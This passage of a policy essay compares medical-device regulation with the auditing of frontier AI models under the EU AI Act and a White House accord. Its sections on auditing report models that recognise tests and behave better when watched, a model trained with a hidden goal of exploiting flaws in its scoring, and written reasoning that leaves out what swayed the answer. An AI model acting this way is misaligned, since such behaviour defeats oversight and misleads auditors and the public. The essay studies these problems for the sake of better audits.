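The products that patients use most are largely outside this debate. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a table salt substitute. It suggested sodium bromide, which is toxic, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his doctors repeated the question, ChatGPT suggested bromide again without a warning.

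In January 2026 the FDA revised two policies that affect health software. Its decision support guidance does not exempt chatbots that advise patients. Its wellness policy, which the agency loosened, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example by giving advice on sleep or exercise, but not products that diagnose or treat disease. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA application.

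A general chatbot doesn't need either exemption if it isn't a device. Whether it is one depends on its intended use, and developers generally offer these products for writing, research and conversation rather than diagnosis. A company that sold a chatbot to diagnose rashes would need authorisation, even though a general chatbot can give the same answer about the same photograph without it. The FDA can also infer intended use from advertising and product design, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine whether a chatbot is a device. So far, though, commercial chatbots have remained outside the agency's oversight.

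Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that it wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA would struggle to provide this under current law, which starts from what the seller intends the product to do rather than what people ask it.

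## What the device record implies for auditing frontier models

Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely leave their customers to decide the intended use. People use the same model to write software, draft contracts and ask about chest pain. EU law and a White House agreement now call for outside scrutiny of these models. Device regulators have spent years overseeing software that nobody can fully explain, so their record is a useful guide to what such scrutiny can achieve.

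### How the mechanisms compare

The main tools of device regulation all have rough counterparts at the AI companies.

| Device mechanism | Nearest frontier counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Usage policy, the developer's rules for customers | It forbids some uses and leaves the rest open, so it doesn't fix what the developer must prove |
| Accuracy test | Capability and safety evaluations | Many tasks have no agreed right answer, and no set of test cases represents every user |
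| Labelling | System card, a report that the developer publishes with a new model | The developer decides most of what goes in |
| Notified body | Outside auditor | The developer can release the model without the auditor's approval |
| Change control plan | Safety framework | The developer writes the limits and can rewrite them |
| Incident report | Serious incident duty | Harm can arise in any field, often without anyone connecting it to the model |

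Frontier models have no intended use, and this causes most of the other problems in auditing them. The FDA knew what a fair test of IDx-DR would be because the device's intended use was narrow. A model's usage policy may forbid customers to build weapons with it, but the policy requires no evidence about the thousands of uses it allows.

Incentives also differ. IDx's device had to detect eye disease to pass its test. A developer checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen would usually prefer the model to fail, because success may trigger expensive safeguards, and a half-hearted test makes that failure more likely.

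Those safeguards come from safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how developers using these frameworks define levels of dangerous capability, then apply stronger security and tighter release controls to a model that reaches one. By contrast, a medical device that gains a new ability falls outside its change control plan, so a similar plan would not suit frontier models, since new abilities are the main reason for training a new one.

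System cards are often longer than the FDA's public summaries, but no special controls specify what they must contain. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the cards varied widely in what they disclosed about outside testing. Some left out the methods, and some didn't name the evaluators.

### What EU law requires

The EU has made several of these mechanisms compulsory. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce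 them a year later.

A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that don't sign must show this another way. Most leading American developers signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The 15-day deadline matches the general one for devices under the MDR.

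The EU has no notified body for frontier models. Once the developer has done its own assessment and filed the report, it can release the model without waiting for a certificate. The Commission can demand information, fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model, but it normally does so after people have started using the model.

Incident reporting could work better for frontier models than for devices in one respect. Developers usually run the models on their own computers and can search past conversations for a known failure, while a mammography company may never learn which patients turned out to have cancer. But a conversation log seldom shows what the user did next, so if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient takes it, the developer may never find out.

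The rules' narrow scope is another weakness. Brundage and colleagues compared several sets of rules and found that the EU code only partly covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The frontier AI laws of California and New York don't cover these harms at all.

### The White House accord

The United States relies on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

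1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

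The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

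Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything.

The auditor's task resembles only half of a notified body's work, the assessment of the maker's quality system. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the company's controls are working, but there is no standard for how safe the model itself must be. If a company's controls are weak but work as designed, an auditor could truthfully give a favourable report.

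A separate executive order of 2 June set up government vetting of the most advanced models for national security risks, lasting up to a month before release. Participation is also voluntary, Newsday (2026) reported. In a letter of 9 September published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the confidential framework behind the order. FDA guidance isn't binding either, but unlike this framework, it is public and backed by the FDA's power to refuse to clear a device.

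### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor puts 3,000 questions to a model and it never gives a dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of 3,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

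The model could still fail about once in 1,000 uses. Dividing three by the number of clean tests is a quick way to get the same answer.

For a device used on 10,000 patients, that limit would mean at most about ten failures. A popular frontier model can easily reach a billion uses, where the same limit would mean up to a million failures.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
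|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or zero. But an auditor who wants to rule out a rate above 1,000 dangerous answers per billion needs three million clean tests. Somebody also has to judge each answer correctly, which is hard if the danger lies in one wrong number halfway through a long reply.

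The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the model may handle all the versions of a question the same way, and the auditor may learn little more from the 3,000 tests than from 30.

The tests must also resemble actual use. But if 1% of real conversations are about medicines and the auditor copies that proportion, only 30 of the 3,000 questions will be about medicines. Even if all 30 answers are safe, the failure rate on that subject could still be almost 10%. IDx-DR avoided this problem because all its test patients had come for the same examination.

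*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about an opaque system without further assumptions. A device's intended use makes those assumptions fairly reasonable, but somebody has to decide what typical use of a frontier model looks like, and customers may change how they use it within weeks.

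### Tests that the model recognises

A mammography network cannot detect that it is in a trial, but the reasoning frontier models produce before answering often includes the suspicion that they are being tested. If they behave better when they detect signs of a test, a clean audit record may not reflect their behavior in ordinary use.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research had early access to the model and found no new serious misbehaviour in preliminary testing. But the model's outputs so often included suspicions of being tested that Apollo didn't think its results would provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published this and released the model anyway, whereas a device maker could not release a device if its notified body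 had declined to reach a conclusion.

The sampling result is also weaker if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognised 2,100 of the 3,000 tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 900 tests then count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300, or more than three million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognised every test, the auditor could not set a limit. Auditors can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, so they may not know how many tests it recognised.

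More realistic tests would help, such as ones built from real conversations with users' details removed. Auditors could also compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in logged use. A third option is shadow deployment, which the FDA has suggested for generative devices. This is easy for software that drafts a report but harder for a model that acts by itself, because the model's later steps depend on what its earlier ones changed.

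### How much an auditor needs to see

Casper and colleagues sort audits by what the auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the system and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the internals, including the trained weights, and retrain the model to see whether harmful abilities come back. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the model, such as the training data, the source code and the developer's own test results.

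"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and read its outputs. With only that access, they must guess which inputs will cause trouble and may miss failures that only unusual inputs provoke. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is catching its bad outputs. The difference matters if someone could steal the model without the filter.

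Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the automated scoring of its answers, and four teams tried to find that goal. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. With four teams and one artificial goal, the study is more a demonstration than a measurement, but device regulators almost never had this kind of experiment for explanations.

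*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the necessary minimum because it provides direct evidence about the system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. All of this is true, but the paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is hard to accept for a model that can recognise a test.

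Developers' main objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. The FDA faced a similar concern, and it receives detailed technical descriptions in confidence. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards: software that lets auditors run experiments on the weights without copying them, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers.

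### Whether explanation matters more here

London's case for opaque medical devices depends on proof that a device is accurate for a specific use. A frontier model has no specific use, so testing covers much less of what it will do. If auditors understood how the model works, they could predict its behaviour in situations that nobody had tested.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. She can try hundreds of conversations and still miss the ones in which it does. If she examined the model's internal activity and found nothing that distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, she would have better evidence than any number of clean tests could provide, because a model can't adjust its answers to a difference it doesn't represent internally.

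So explanation would be worth more here than in a mammography device, if anyone could supply it reliably.

A model's own account of its reasoning is the easiest explanation to get, but it often leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. An auditor reading the other transcripts would have found a plausible argument but no mention of the hint.

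Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In August 2025 the evaluator METR tested models with harder hints, which they could use only by working through several steps, and the models nearly always showed those steps. Auditors can therefore rely on written reasoning more when a task is too difficult for the model to do without writing anything down, which probably includes many of the most dangerous tasks. They can rely on it much less to detect a simple bias, which is what would worry a patient or a job applicant. These experiments also used models that are now old.

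Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations instead of relying on the model's own account of them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. This is the same problem as a misleading post-hoc explanation in radiology, except that here the researchers could see that the explanation didn't match the calculation.

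They couldn't do this reliably, though, as their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2024, Casper and colleagues had cited sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into understandable features, as a source of recent progress. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the tool did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind.

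An auditor cannot yet certify a frontier model as safe by explaining how it works, because most of the explanation would be missing. Interpretability is better at finding faults than at showing there are none. For its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity inside the model that was linked to suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Behavioural tests alone could not have distinguished general good behaviour from good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test.

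Explanations of medical devices also proved more useful to developers looking for faults than to clinicians. Regulators could ask frontier developers to use explanations to look for faults too, and to report the results. Criterion 4 more or less lets a developer skip tests because it has offered an explanation, and regulators should not allow this for frontier models.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

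Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires both to be based on deep and secure access to private information.

Brundage and colleagues think an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. A developer runs many versions at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved version. A notified body that examines one representative device from a group takes a similar risk. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter. They therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions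 they depend on change.

They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust a report.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | Feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Yes, after early pilots |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Some internals of key systems, samples of training data, safety documents and staff from several teams | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
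| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, with detailed logs | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect deliberate deception by the company | No |

Level 1 is the recommended minimum for all frontier developers, and level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At level 2 the auditor would also check that the model it tested is the one customers are using. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside company held the locked software for a similar reason. The White House accord doesn't specify which level its auditors should reach.

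Auditor independence is a harder problem because companies choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. Notified bodies also depend on fees from the manufacturers they assess, but a member state designates them and can withdraw the designation. The proposal includes a similar check, in which a body with government-approved standards could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. It also calls for waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

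Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. They may be right, but several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from demand for private audits. The FDA's loss of AI scientists in 2025 supports the doubts about government capacity, but it also suggests that the public body overseeing the auditors could run short of experts.

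An audit could also give people too much confidence. The paper mentions an "expectations gap" in finance: the public thinks an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A headline that a model has "passed an audit" would probably have the same effect, especially if it was a level 1 audit that relied heavily on what the company chose to say.

### Approval before release

Others want a regulator to decide whether a model may be released at all. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product reaches the market, because the company needs its permission, and that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply afterwards. The United States does little monitoring of AI devices after they are sold, which fits this argument.

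*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed approval system, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computation applies for permission to train the model. It describes the model, predicts its capabilities and shows that its security is adequate.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer designs an experiment to test each one.
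3. The developer runs the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states how the developer may legally deploy it and what it must keep monitoring.

This resembles writing new special controls for every model. Starting before training makes sense, because a company can use a powerful model internally, or have it stolen, without putting it on sale. However, *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the regulator would need a complete list of what makes a model safe to release and a reliable experiment for each item. The FDA can write such a list for a retinal camera program because it knows what the program is for, but nobody has yet written one for a model that can be used for almost anything.

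In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They argue that it fits frontier AI poorly if applied simplistically. Regulators would struggle to define the product and foresee its harms, risks could spread from one system to another, and many companies share the work of building and deploying a model. They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

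AI Now reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It says FDA-style review works best for a particular application, where someone can check both safety and benefit, and that the possible harms of a base model may be impossible to list in advance. For base models, it suggests looking to how financial regulators handle systemic risk and, at a minimum, requiring clear documentation. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points to the FDA's master files for drug ingredients as a possible model, an idea close to the agency's August 2026 proposal. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's oversight to make recommendations for each layer of the AI supply chain.

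Separating the base model from the application works for a product like UpDoc's diabetes app, but less well when the developer sells the chatbot itself. The man who asked ChatGPT for a salt substitute, for example, was using OpenAI's own product. A regulator could treat the most common risky uses of a chatbot, such as health questions, as applications and test each one separately. That would leave many uses untested, but each result would be easy to interpret.

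Opponents object most strongly to delay. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argues that the FDA's caution already keeps useful drugs from patients, and that officials could block life-saving AI services on a hunch that they might give bad advice. The objection has more force for frontier models than for devices. If the FDA delays a mammography program, doctors lose one tool, but delaying a general model holds up all its uses, including the harmless ones. AI Now concedes that the FDA's hurdles limit competition between drug companies, and a rule that only the largest AI developers could afford to follow would probably do the same in AI.

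A regulator could allow a limited release while tests continue, as Britain's commission on AI in healthcare has proposed for medical products. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would survive a legal challenge in the United States, although AI Now lists free speech law among the unsettled questions. The paper also argues that such regulation could leave agencies room to adapt the rules. Review can be quick when the developer and the regulator agree on what to test, as it was when the FDA authorised IDx-DR in three months.

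An approval process can also be too lenient. Most AI devices in the United States were cleared through 510(k), which relies on a device's similarity to one already on the market and often requires no new trial in patients. Frontier developers release new versions so often that a regulator would face strong pressure to offer them a similar shortcut. This would be riskier for frontier models than for devices, because a new version may have abilities that nobody tested in the old one.
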